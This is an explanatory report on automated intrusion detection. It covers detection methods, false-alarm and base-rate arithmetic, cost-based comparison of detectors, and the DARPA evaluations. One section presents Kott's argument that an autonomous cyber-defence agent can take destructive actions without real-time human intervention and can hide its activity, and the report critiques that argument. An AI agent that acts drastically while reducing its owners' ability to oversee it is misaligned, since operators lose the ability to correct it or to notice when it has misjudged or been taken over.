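# When automated intrusion detection fails: errors, evasion and responsibility

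## How automated intrusion detection works and the ways it fails

Intrusion detection means noticing when someone has entered a computer system without permission, or is misusing the permission they have. Organisations handed much of this work to software decades ago, because their machines write far more records in a day than any staff could read. An intrusion detection system watches network traffic or the activity on a computer and raises an alert when it detects a likely intrusion. Related products can also cut a connection, lock an account or isolate a machine. "Machine defender" is a convenient name for any software that detects or responds to intrusions without a person deciding each case. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency, already called such systems essential to the security of nearly every organisation. They are also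 fallible, and intruders study them. Anyone who relies on one needs to know how and how often it fails, and who bears the loss.

### From a login record to a response

Suppose an intruder has obtained a payroll clerk's password and logs in with it at 2:40 on a Tuesday morning. Because the name and password are correct, the login server opens a session. It also records the account, the time and the network address the request came from. A detector's only evidence is telemetry, which consists of records like this one, network traffic and lists of the programs a computer has started.

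In the usual arrangement described by NIST, sensors collect telemetry from networks, and small programs called agents collect it from individual computers. Both send the data to a management server, a database stores it, and staff view it on a console. Many organisations add security information and event management (SIEM) software, which imports logs from different products and searches them for related events. A SIEM might link the clerk's night login to a burst of file reading on the payroll server ten minutes later.

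The detector compares the record with its patterns or with its profile of the clerk's habits. If the mismatch is large enough, it sends an alert to the security operations centre (SOC), a team equipped to receive alerts and decide what to do about them. The team starts with triage, quickly sorting alerts into those to investigate and those to close. An analyst might check whether the clerk has worked at night before and whether the address belongs to a hotel. If the login still looks wrong, the analyst telephones the clerk, ends the session and resets the password. Software can also handle the response. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes platforms for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). These run a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps with conditions attached, and can revoke access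 or isolate a computer with very little human input.

A fault early in this chain undermines every later step. If the login server's records never reach the SIEM, even the best detector can't analyze them. Mohsin and colleagues single out missing logs from domain controllers, the servers that check passwords on many office networks, because the gap can hide an intruder's movement between machines.

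### Anderson's masquerader and Denning's model

Stolen passwords have been a problem for intrusion detection since the field began. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultancy report for an unnamed customer, examined what a security officer could learn from audit trails, the records that mainframe computers kept mainly for billing. It called a person who uses someone else's name and password a masquerader, and acknowledged that the computer treats this person as the legitimate user. The masquerader might still be detected because his use adds to the owner's. It may occur at odd hours, be too frequent, or involve too much data or unfamiliar files.

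An employee who abuses his own access is harder to find because the abuse may produce no extra activity to detect. James P. Anderson Co. held that no statistical method would catch small abuses. The clandestine user is the hardest to find, because he has seized supervisory control of the machine and can work below the level at which it records activity, or stop the recording. The company proposed keeping separate records at many points in a system, so that such an intruder would have to subvert all of them, but acknowledged that this would also mean more work for whoever read the records.

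For odd hours it offered a simple measure. Let A be a user's normal number of logins in a given hour of the day and B the number on the day under examination. Then, summing over the 24 hours,

score = Σ (A − B)²

Five sample users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, and according to the report, a sensible cutoff should flag the 107 and the 41. The score measures only how far a user's day departed from habit, so it can't distinguish an intruder from a clerk who broke routine to meet a deadline. And as the report noted, no login can be out of hours for someone whose normal hours cover the whole day.

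The prototype also flagged any session whose length or data volume was more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean for sessions of its kind. If those quantities follow a normal distribution, that rule flags about one harmless session in a hundred for each quantity (the report gives the figure as five). False alarms were therefore built into the method, as was delay. The program ran once a day, so the security officer would have heard of our 2:40 login on Wednesday at the earliest.

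In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning turned the approach into a general model, with statistical profiles of normal behaviour and rules for comparing new audit records against them. Her model did not depend on a particular make of computer or kind of attack, so many later systems could build on it.

### Signatures, anomalies and trained classifiers

A signature is a description of something known to be bad, such as a sequence of bytes from a piece of malware or a request that exploits a known flaw. The detector compares each event with its list of signatures, and the analyst can see what matched. Coverage is also easy to state. NIST (2003) observed that one could count a signature system's signatures and map them to standard names, whereas for other designs one would have to work out which known attacks the method could catch. However, an attack that is not on the list raises no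 alert, and neither does a known attack that someone has altered enough to break the match. There is always a gap between the first use of a new attack and the arrival of its signature. With a stolen password, a later signature won't solve the problem, because a correct password typed into the correct form contains no bad pattern. A signature could only match something else about the login, such as a request from an address already on a list of criminal machines.

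Anomaly detection is Anderson's approach. The software learns what is normal for a user, a machine or a network and raises an alert on large departures. It can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, and of the three methods it is the best suited to the clerk's account at 2:40. But it misses an intruder who behaves normally, such as one who logs in at ten in the morning and opens the files that the clerk opens. If the intruder was already inside during the learning period, the software learns to treat the intrusion as normal. It also raises false alarms, because most unusual behaviour is innocent, such as when people change jobs, travel or work late.

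To train a classifier, developers collect many examples labelled "harmless" or "malicious", and a learning algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until it separates the two groups. The function then scores each new event, and the system raises an alert if the score crosses a threshold. A classifier can recognise variants that no exact signature would match, but it is unreliable on events that differ from its examples. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was built on and the data it meets in use. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, the opening chapter of a book on defensive software, reports the book's argument that agents can hardly depend on training from labelled examples, since both attackers' techniques and the systems under attack change. A more basic problem with detecting stolen passwords is that a company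 may know of very few past cases, and those it never discovered are labelled "harmless" in the training data.

Most organisations run several detectors because each kind misses different attacks. NIST advised combining software that watches the network with software that runs on individual computers. A common type of software for individual computers today is endpoint detection and response (EDR), which records activity, raises alerts and can block a program or isolate the machine.

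### Four outcomes of a judgement

Every detection method's judgements have four possible outcomes. InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* gives their standard names: a true positive is an alert on a real intrusion, a false positive is an alert on legitimate activity, a false negative is an intrusion that raises no alert, and a true negative is legitimate activity that raises no alert. In plainer words, a false positive is a "false alarm" and a false negative is a "miss". The counts below are invented and cover one month of logins at one company.

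| | Intruder | Rightful user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 (true positives) | 192 (false alarms) | 200 |
| No alert | 2 (misses) | 9,798 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of intrusions that raise an alert, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise one, here 192 of 9,990, or about 1.9%. An analyst who opens an alert cares about precision, the share of alerts that are real intrusions, which is 8 of 200, or 4%. Precision is this low, even though the other two rates look good, because intruders made only 10 of the 10,000 logins. That proportion, 0.1%, is called the base rate.

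Lowering the threshold turns some misses into true positives, but it also turns some true negatives into false alarms. The rates don't transfer well between networks. NIST defined the probability of false alarms for a given environment and a particular time frame, so a rate measured on a bank's network is a poor guide to the rate on a hospital's, where doctors log in all night.

### Six ways to fail

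The payroll clerk's account can illustrate all of them.

1. The machine defender misses the intrusion. The intruder logs in at ten in the morning, when the clerk usually does, and no alert appears.
2. It raises a false alarm. The clerk herself logs in at midnight to finish the year-end accounts, and an analyst spends half an hour finding that out.
3. An intruder evades it, which means changing the attack so that it still works but the detector does not flag it. Guessing that large transfers attract attention, the intruder keeps each one small.
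4. An intruder disables it or turns it against its owner. With an administrator's password, the intruder switches off the monitoring on the payroll server or uses the security console to look up the company's weak points.
5. Nobody acts on its correct alert. The warning about the night login reaches the SOC among several hundred others, and an analyst closes it with the rest.
6. Its own response does damage. The software locks the payroll account on the morning when salaries are due, and the person using it was the clerk.

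Evasion produces a miss, but it deserves its own entry because a detection rate describes only the attacks tested. An intruder who adapts to the detector produces different attacks, with a different detection rate. On the fourth failure, NIST warned that attackers often target detection systems, either to stop them detecting attacks or to read the host configurations and known vulnerabilities they store.

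The table of outcomes doesn't show most of the failures in this list. It counts a correct alert as a true positive even if an analyst closed it unread. A detector that an intruder has switched off produces no alerts, which on a console looks much like a night without attacks. The table counts a false alarm once, whether it took two minutes of an analyst's time or stopped the payroll. Accuracy figures are therefore evidence about the first two failures and only weak evidence about the rest.

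### From alerts to blocking to agents

How much the sixth failure matters depends on what the software is allowed to do by itself. An intrusion detection system in the narrow sense only raises alerts, while an intrusion prevention system can also try to stop what it detects. Administrators can usually turn blocking on or off for each type of alert, according to NIST, so a company might block known malware immediately and send odd-hour logins to a person. This division is sensible because a wrong alert takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, whereas a wrong block stops somebody else from working. Playbooks automate a sequence of actions instead of just one, though a person still writes the sequence in advance. An AI agent goes further by choosing which records to examine, inferring what happened and selecting the response.

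Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy for SOC work, from manual to fully autonomous. They argue that the right level depends on how complex and critical the task is and how much trust the decision requires. For example, a SOC might let software sort alerts on its own but require a person's approval before a server is isolated. They illustrate the scheme with an assistant built on a language model in a simulated network, which doesn't show how such a SOC would perform against real intruders.

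Official guidance has lagged behind these steps. NIST published a draft revision of its 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* in 2012 but later retired the draft without finalizing it, noting in July 2022 that the comments on it no longer fitted current technologies or threats.

### Kott's trade-off

The fullest case for letting software respond to intrusions on its own comes from military research. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) sets out a design prepared for a NATO research group. In its scenario, malware has entered the computers of a vehicle or drone, and the enemy is jamming the radio link. No expert is on board or able to connect remotely, so an agent running on the vehicle's own computers must find and counter the malware.

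Kott calls such an agent "a doer, not merely a watcher". It observes the state of the system, works out what is wrong, predicts what the malware will do next and draws up one or more plans. It then weighs their risks, carries one out and checks the effects, adjusting the plan if something goes wrong. When there is no time for this, it falls back on simple rules such as "if this condition, then that action". Its actions can be destructive and include deleting or quarantining software, stopping processes and cutting connections.

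Kott concedes that nothing can guarantee the safety of the computer the agent is defending. The agent may break the machine, disable software the owner needs or corrupt data. The central trade-off is therefore between that risk and the losses that follow if the agent does nothing. In the military version, those losses include death and destruction, which makes a good deal of collateral damage to a computer look acceptable.

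Kott leaves the comparison in words, but a line of algebra shows what it demands. Write p for the probability that the alert is real, D for the loss that acting would avert if it is, and H for the harm that acting would do if it is not. Ignoring the side effects of a justified response, acting has the lower expected loss when p × D > (1 − p) × H, or

p > H / (H + D)

Suppose the night intruder could cost the company $50,000. Locking the clerk's account wrongly costs perhaps $500 in lost work, so locking it is worthwhile whenever p, the probability that the alert is real, exceeds about 1%. Disconnecting the whole payroll system wrongly might cost $40,000, so that is worthwhile only if p exceeds about 44%. With the 4% precision in the table above, the software should lock the account and leave the system connected. These figures are made up, but in general the same alert can justify one action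 and not another, so an agent needs a fair estimate of p to choose between them.

Kott thinks human intervention in real time, the obvious safeguard, is unlikely to help. He compares it to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian appears, who is out of practice and less alert than the machine. He argues that cyber-defence is even harder for people because of the volume of information and the speed of events. He would have people set the agent's goals and rules and test it beforehand, then adjust the goals at leisure while it runs.

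This is an argument from analogy, and Kott offers no trial in which people intervened and made things worse. It is strongest in the kind of setting it was written for, such as a jammed drone that cannot reach an operator. A company with a SOC on call at 2:40 can automatically lock the clerk's account, which is easy to undo, and leave drastic steps to a person who telephones the clerk first. Kott's design leaves some room for human involvement. Where communications allow, it keeps a remote control centre, with a protocol for handing responsibility back and forth. In exceptional cases, the agent may have to contact a human controller or shut itself down.

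Kott and colleagues expect enemy malware to hunt for the agent and destroy it, so they want the agent to hide itself and its activity. Kott also wants it to explain its decisions to its owners, because people will come to trust it only by seeing what it does and why. These goals are hard to reconcile. The agent's reports may help an intruder find it, but with fewer reports the owner is less able to notice that the agent has misjudged a harmless program or that someone else now controls it.

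## What can be calculated about false alarms and misses

Kott's trade-off depends on p, the precision of an alert. The detection rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate determine p. Developers can estimate the first two by testing. The base rate depends on the site where the detector runs, and it is often so low that it affects p more than the other two rates do.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

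Write I for an intrusion and A for an alert. Of all the events a detector examines, a share P(I) × P(A | I) are intrusions that raise an alert, and a share P(not I) × P(A | not I) are harmless events that raise one. Precision is the intrusions' part of the total:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Bayes' theorem converts the probability of an alert given an intrusion into the probability of an intrusion given an alert. For the month of 10,000 logins tabulated earlier, it gives 0.001 × 0.8 / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.0192), or 4%, the same answer as counting.

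The theorem is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds after the alert = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The odds that any one of those logins was an intruder's were 1 to 999. An alert was strong evidence, multiplying those odds by about 42, but it raised them only to 1 to 24.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used a medical test to illustrate the problem. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

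### Axelsson's million records a day

Axelsson then imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that its computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day and that one or two people a day try to break in. He estimated ten records per intrusion from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in the logs of SunOS, a version of Unix. Two intrusions a day would therefore produce 20 of the million records, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

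Suppose the detector has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and flags about ten harmless records a day. If it also flags all 20 intrusive records, then 20 of its 30 alerts are real, a precision of two-thirds (Axelsson rounds it down to 66%). At a more realistic detection rate of 0.7, it flags 14 intrusive records and ten harmless ones, and precision is 58%. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even if the detector misses nothing. The 1999 text misprints the two-thirds as "0.66%". The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, has the correct figure.

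| False alarm rate | Harmless records flagged per day | Precision at detection rate 1.0 | Precision at detection rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |

Raising the detection rate from 0.7 to 1.0 adds at most nine percentage points to the precision in this table, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 46. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detection system. That is true of precision, but the detection rate still determines how many intruders go undetected, so a buyer can't neglect it.

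The absence of an alert is almost worthless as evidence that a record is harmless. At this site, 99.998% of records are harmless before any detector processes them. Among the records that a detector with a detection rate of 0.7 leaves unflagged, the share is 99.9994%. A vendor whose product never raised an alert could truthfully advertise that 99.998% of the records it passes are harmless.

### How much rests on the assumptions

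Axelsson had no figures for how often real intrusions occur, and he called his probabilities subjective. He was also counting attempts, which are more common than successful break-ins. If a company with the same volume of records suffered one intrusion a year, a detector with a detection rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would flag seven intrusive records and about 3,650 harmless ones over the year. Its precision would be 0.2% instead of 58%.

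He expected the base rate to fall over time, because faster computers write more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, a paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, Erbacher (2022) argues that this is roughly what happened. He estimates that false positive percentages for detectors that don't use signatures had fallen tenfold at most in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by much more.

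A second assumption, which Axelsson believed, is that staff will stop checking alerts if too many are false. Unless they do, low precision doesn't make a detector useless. By the inequality given earlier for Kott's trade-off, an alert with a 2% chance of being real is worth checking as long as catching the intrusion saves about 50 times what a wasted check costs. Half an hour of an analyst's time easily meets that condition if the alternative is a payroll theft. Axelsson's evidence came from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection. The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that a site needs a false alarm rate near 1 in 100,000 also depends on security analysts reacting to false alarms as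 operators in those other industries seemed to.

### Grouping records into incidents

Modern products often combine related records into one incident before they alert anyone. Axelsson's calculation can still apply to these products, even if they no longer make a million separate judgements a day.

Axelsson already grouped the data by treating ten audit records as one "event", which gave him 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. This divides the intrusive and harmless records by the same number, so the base rate is still 2 in 100,000 and every precision in the table stays the same. The workload shrinks, though, because a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 now produces one false alarm a day instead of ten.

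Grouping alerts by user can lower precision. Suppose that Axelsson's site has 25 users, that its two intruders use two different accounts, and that the detector opens one incident per day for any account with at least one flagged record. At a detection rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector flags 14 intrusive records and ten harmless ones. The 14 intrusive records become two incidents. If the ten false alarms fall at random across the users, they produce seven or eight incidents on innocent accounts. An analyst then opens about ten incidents instead of 24 alerts, but only about a fifth of the incidents are real, compared with 58% of the alerts. If a single faulty backup program caused all ten false alarms, however, grouping would merge them into one incident, and two out of three incidents would be real. Whether grouping helps therefore depends on how much the false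 alarms cluster, which has to be measured at each site.

Combining different kinds of evidence helps more. Suppose two signals, such as a login at an odd hour and a burst of file reading, each appear in 70% of intrusions and in 1 in 1,000 harmless events. Each signal multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 700. If they are independent, the two together multiply the odds by 490,000, which gives a precision of about 91% at Axelsson's base rate. But both signals appear in only 49% of intrusions, so requiring both would miss the rest. Independence is doubtful here, because a clerk finishing the year-end accounts at midnight will log in at an odd hour and read a lot of files for the same innocent reason.

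Waiting is another way to collect evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses detection user by user and derives how long a company should wait after a signal before acting. In its simulations, a simplified version of the optimal waiting rule did better than acting whenever Bayes' theorem favours it or after a fixed number of signals. But an intruder can continue the attack during the wait, so waiting suits slow misuse of an account better than malware that spreads in minutes.

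At the opposite extreme, a detector might judge every packet, the small unit in which networks carry data. Erbacher took a site that receives 2.5 terabytes a day (a 2011 figure), or about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of packets raise false alarms, the site gets roughly 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, it would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. No one would run a security operations center (SOC) this way, and Erbacher notes that data grouped into sessions are less of a problem. His calculation is most useful as a warning about research papers that treat a false alarm rate of a fraction of a percent as low.

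Erbacher also challenges the common reply that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance during triage, which he says nobody had validated. He wants researchers to study false alarms as closely as they study detected attacks, recording what kinds occur and how easily software could remove them.

### Comparing detectors by cost

Before comparing two products, a buyer has to check that their figures measure the same thing. Erbacher found researchers using "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. In the table of 10,000 logins, the false alarm rate, the share of harmless logins that raised an alert, is 1.9%. Some of the papers he examined would instead report 96%, the share of alerts that were false. Others would report 20%, the share of intrusions missed, or 11%, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. One survey he criticises listed such figures together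 as if they were comparable.

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. The detector in the login table is 98.1% accurate, but one that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate, because 9,990 of the 10,000 logins were harmless.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false alarm rate at each setting of its threshold. At one end, the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero; at the other, it flags everything and both are one. A detector that flagged events at random would fall on the straight line between these ends, so a useful one has to lie above it. If one detector's curve lies above another's everywhere, it is the better of the two. The curves alone aren't enough to choose a threshold setting, or to choose between detectors whose curves cross.

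Two hypothetical detectors process Axelsson's day of a million records. Detector A has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Detector B has a detection rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

| | Intrusive records missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 2 | 100 | 15% |
| Detector B | 6 | 10 | 58% |

Let M be the loss from a miss and F the loss from a false alarm. The total loss for the day is 2M + 100F with A and 6M + 10F with B, so A's is lower only if 4M > 90F, meaning that the loss from a miss is more than 22.5 times the loss from a false alarm. The threshold is the same if one counts ten-record events instead of records, but a miss then means missing a whole intrusion.

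If a false alarm costs $25 of an analyst's time, A is the better choice whenever a missed intrusion costs more than about $560. The payroll intruder could cost the company $50,000, so A is better in that case. But if the software responds to each alert by disconnecting the payroll system, and each false alert then costs $40,000, a miss costs only 1.25 times as much as a false alarm and B is cheaper. The choice of detector therefore depends on how the company responds to alerts. If a miss cost less than about 0.7 times as much as a false alarm, the company would do better to ignore alerts from both detectors.

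Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the general version, which builds on a formula they had derived in 2001. Let p now stand for the base rate, α for the false alarm rate, β for the miss rate and C for the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If the company acts on alerts and only on alerts, the expected cost per event, counted in false alarms, is

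(1 − p) × α + C × p × β

They compare this with the cost of ignoring alerts and the cost of treating every event as an intrusion, and choose the lowest. They reject the area under the ROC curve, a popular summary score, because it leaves out p and C.

Their example takes its base rate from a 1998 test sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had 43 attempted intrusions among 660,000 network sessions in a day. It sets C, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, at 500 and uses a detector with five possible settings. The setting with the lowest expected cost has a detection rate of 0.72 and a false alarm rate of 15 in 100,000. In a day it would produce 12 misses and 99 false alarms, with a precision of only 24%. An operator who wanted higher precision could choose the strictest setting, which has a detection rate of 0.60 and a false alarm rate of 2 in 100,000. That would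 produce just 13 false alarms and raise precision to 66%, but it would also miss about 17 intrusions, and by their formula its expected cost is about 40% higher.

The method is only as accurate as the cost estimates it uses, and Ulvila and Gaffney concede that companies are reluctant to share such figures. They recommend that each organisation estimate its own. Their model also assumes an immediate and effective response to a detected intrusion. In a SOC that leaves alerts unread, a setting that produces many false alarms costs more than the formula predicts, because false alarms also delay the response to real intrusions.

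### What a clean test proves

All these formulas need a miss rate, and a vendor may report that its product missed nothing in a test. Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained to them a rule that the statistician Hanley had set out in 1983. If the true miss rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result satisfies

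(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, then, the miss rate is at most about 3/n. The approximation works well for n above 30 and is close even at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact figure is 14%.

A product that detects all 20 attacks in a test may therefore still have a miss rate of one in seven. A product that misses one attack in 20 would pass such a test 36% of the time. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attacks without a miss, and a single miss among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The highest risk that the results could not exclude ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

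The same rule applies to false alarms, for which large samples are easier to collect. To show that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs 300,000 harmless events without an alert, and Axelsson's hypothetical site produces that many in three days. But a test over three days in June may be a poor guide to the rate in December, because it includes no work on year-end accounts.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Three hundred slight variants of one piece of malware are not 300 independent trials, because whatever lets the detector catch one probably lets it catch the rest. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Intruders who study the detector and adapt to it use different attacks, so a test with no misses does not bound how often they will succeed.

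A company may want to bound the failure rate of a whole chain in which telemetry arrives, the detector raises an alert and an analyst acts on it. Suppose it has tested each link 100 times without a failure. The rule of three gives each link a 95% upper bound of 3%, and adding these gives 9%. That total is too pessimistic, because if each link failed 3% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in all three sets of tests would be 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism in this way. If the links fail independently, the 95% bound for the chain is about 3%.

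### Two detectors with a shared blind spot

A second detector helps only to the extent that it catches intrusions the first one misses. If two detectors each miss 10% of intrusions and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of intrusions.

Now suppose that 5% of intrusions are invisible to both, perhaps because the computers involved send no logs. Each detector still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the visible intrusions (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10). If those remaining misses are independent, the joint miss rate is

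0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent detectors. A third detector of the same kind would bring it down only to about 5.01%, and no number of them could bring it below 5%. Money spent on collecting the missing logs would do more good than a third product.

Each detector also adds its own false alarms. If both have a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and the company responds to an alert from either, the combined rate is nearly 2 in 100,000. At Axelsson's base rate, precision falls from 64% with one detector to about 49% with two. If the company responds only when both raise an alert, it avoids nearly all false alarms, provided the detectors' false alarms are independent, but it misses 19% of intrusions even without a shared blind spot.

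Ulvila and Gaffney calculated that a second, independent copy of their detector would cut the expected cost per session in the DARPA example by more than two-thirds, from about 0.009 to less than 0.003. They said the two detectors might use completely different methods. If half of each detector's misses came from a weakness they shared, the same formula would give about 0.006. A second detector would still be worth having, but it would reduce the expected cost by about 40% instead of 70%.

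Two products are likely to miss some of the same intrusions. They may read the same incomplete logs, or their developers may have trained them on the same examples. A thief who types the correct password at the usual hour and opens the usual files leaves little for any product to find. The 5% figure is invented, and the real rate could change, because an intruder who discovers what both detectors overlook can use that method every time.

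### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Better engineering cannot remove every error in virus detection, although the calculations so far leave that possibility open. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no detector can examine any program and always decide correctly whether it is a virus. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one.

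The proof, already in Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, assumes that a detector can be right about every program and derives a contradiction. A program could contain a copy of the detector and run it on its own code. If the answer is "virus", the program does nothing harmful, and if the answer is "not a virus", it infects other programs. The detector is wrong in both cases, so no detector can be right about every program. Computer scientists call the question of whether a program is a virus undecidable for this reason.

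Watching what a program does runs into the same problem as reading its code. Cohen's example was a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program. A compiler that produces a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition, although it is doing its ordinary job. Whether it does harm depends on the input it receives, so judging its behaviour means judging that input, which leads back to the undecidable question.

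The theorem rules out only a detector that avoids both false alarms and misses for all possible programs. It does not determine how many errors a detector must make. A product that failed only on a few contrived programs would satisfy the theorem, as would one that failed on half of all the malware it scanned. A detector can even eliminate one kind of error completely, by flagging every program to avoid misses or flagging none to avoid false alarms.

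Cohen wrote that every virus can be caught by some detector, but every detector can be evaded by some virus. He therefore suggested that defenders might accept some false alarms and some misses to catch a large number of viruses. Evans (2017) similarly argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should look for methods that work well in practice.

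The theorem also has little bearing on the login at 2:40. A virus detector has the whole program, and the difficulty is predicting what it will do. The login record contains a correct name, a correct password, a time and an address, and it could be identical whether the clerk or a thief logged in. Even with unlimited computing power, the detector would need more evidence to tell them apart, such as a confirmation sent from the clerk's telephone.

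## Tests with recorded or scripted attacks

Axelsson's arithmetic and Ulvila and Gaffney's cost formula both use the detection rate and the false alarm rate as inputs. Testers usually measure these rates by running a detector against attacks they fixed in advance, either recorded as network traffic or launched from a script. They can then test every detector on the same attacks, and other researchers can repeat the test. The measured rates are more useful to a buyer if the attacks and harmless traffic in the test closely resemble those on the buyer's own network.

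### An imitation air force base

In 1998 Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, ran the first large comparison of intrusion detection systems, with funding from DARPA. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes three ways the team considered obtaining traffic. Recording a working network during live attacks would have exposed private messages and could have damaged the network. Removing the private material from recordings would have meant checking every email, file transfer and web page, and attacks inserted afterwards might have left telltale traces. The team therefore chose the third option, building a private network and generating all the traffic themselves.

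The test imitated the traffic between a small air force base and the internet. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers, who sent mail, browsed saved copies of websites and logged in to remote machines. Modified software made a handful of computers look like thousands. Some emails contained artificial text with the same word-pair frequencies as a set of about 10,000 real messages. People did the jobs too complicated to script, such as upgrading software.

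The testers launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, tuned their systems on it, and then ran them on two weeks of traffic without labels. Each group returned a list of network connections, scored by how likely each was to belong to an attack. For each list, the testers gradually lowered the score needed to count as an alarm and plotted the share of attacks detected against false alarms per day, a variant of the ROC curve. Flagging one connection earned full credit for a break-in, but for scans and floods, which can involve thousands of packets, the credit was the fraction of packets flagged.

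| Kind of attack | Attacks in the test | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: scanning machines for weaknesses | 17 | almost 97%, with about 8 false alarms a day |
| Denial of service: disrupting a machine or service | 43 | 65%, with very few false alarms |
| User to root: an ordinary user seizes full control | 38 | 60–70%, with fewer than 4 false alarms a day |
| Remote to local: an outsider gains access | 22 | below 35% |

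The samples were small, and the testers put two standard deviations at 12 to 18 percentage points. Detection was much worse for denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks that had not appeared in the training weeks. The 1998 team wrote that the best systems missed roughly half of these. In a later summary, the team put detection below 25%, compared with about 80% for the old attacks in those two categories.

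Ulvila and Gaffney's worked example, with 43 attempts among 660,000 sessions, needs a small correction. Lippmann and colleagues report about 66,000 harmless sessions a day over ten test days, and 43 denial-of-service attacks in the whole test. The example's 12 misses and 99 false alarms would therefore be spread over ten days instead of one, but the base rate is unaffected.

A second round followed a year later. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report the results in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, which covered eight groups, more than 200 attacks of 58 types and a wider set of targets that included a Windows NT machine. Two of the three training weeks now contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn from clean traffic. The scoring was also simplified. An alert counted as a hit if it named the right machine and came during the attack or within a minute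 before or after it. The testers scored each system only on the kinds of attack its developers had said it could detect, so ignoring whole categories did not lower a system's score.

The best systems in each category detected an average of 72% of 113 old, undisguised attacks and 19% of 45 new ones, while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. Ten of the attack types went undetected by every system. Some systems missed attacks because they didn't monitor the protocol involved. Others had rules that flagged only fast scans, so a slow scan that collected much the same information raised no alert.

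### McHugh's objections

A year later, McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* criticized the project at length. McHugh knew of no other large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation. Most of his objections concern evidence that the testers had not published, which is a less serious criticism than saying they had made errors.

McHugh was most worried about the false alarm figures, because all the harmless traffic was artificial. The testers had matched some of its statistics to real traffic, such as word frequencies in emails, but had published nothing to show that a detector would raise similar false alarms on both. Real networks carry a lot of harmless rubbish, including malformed packets and sudden floods caused by badly written software. As far as he could tell, the simulation left this out.

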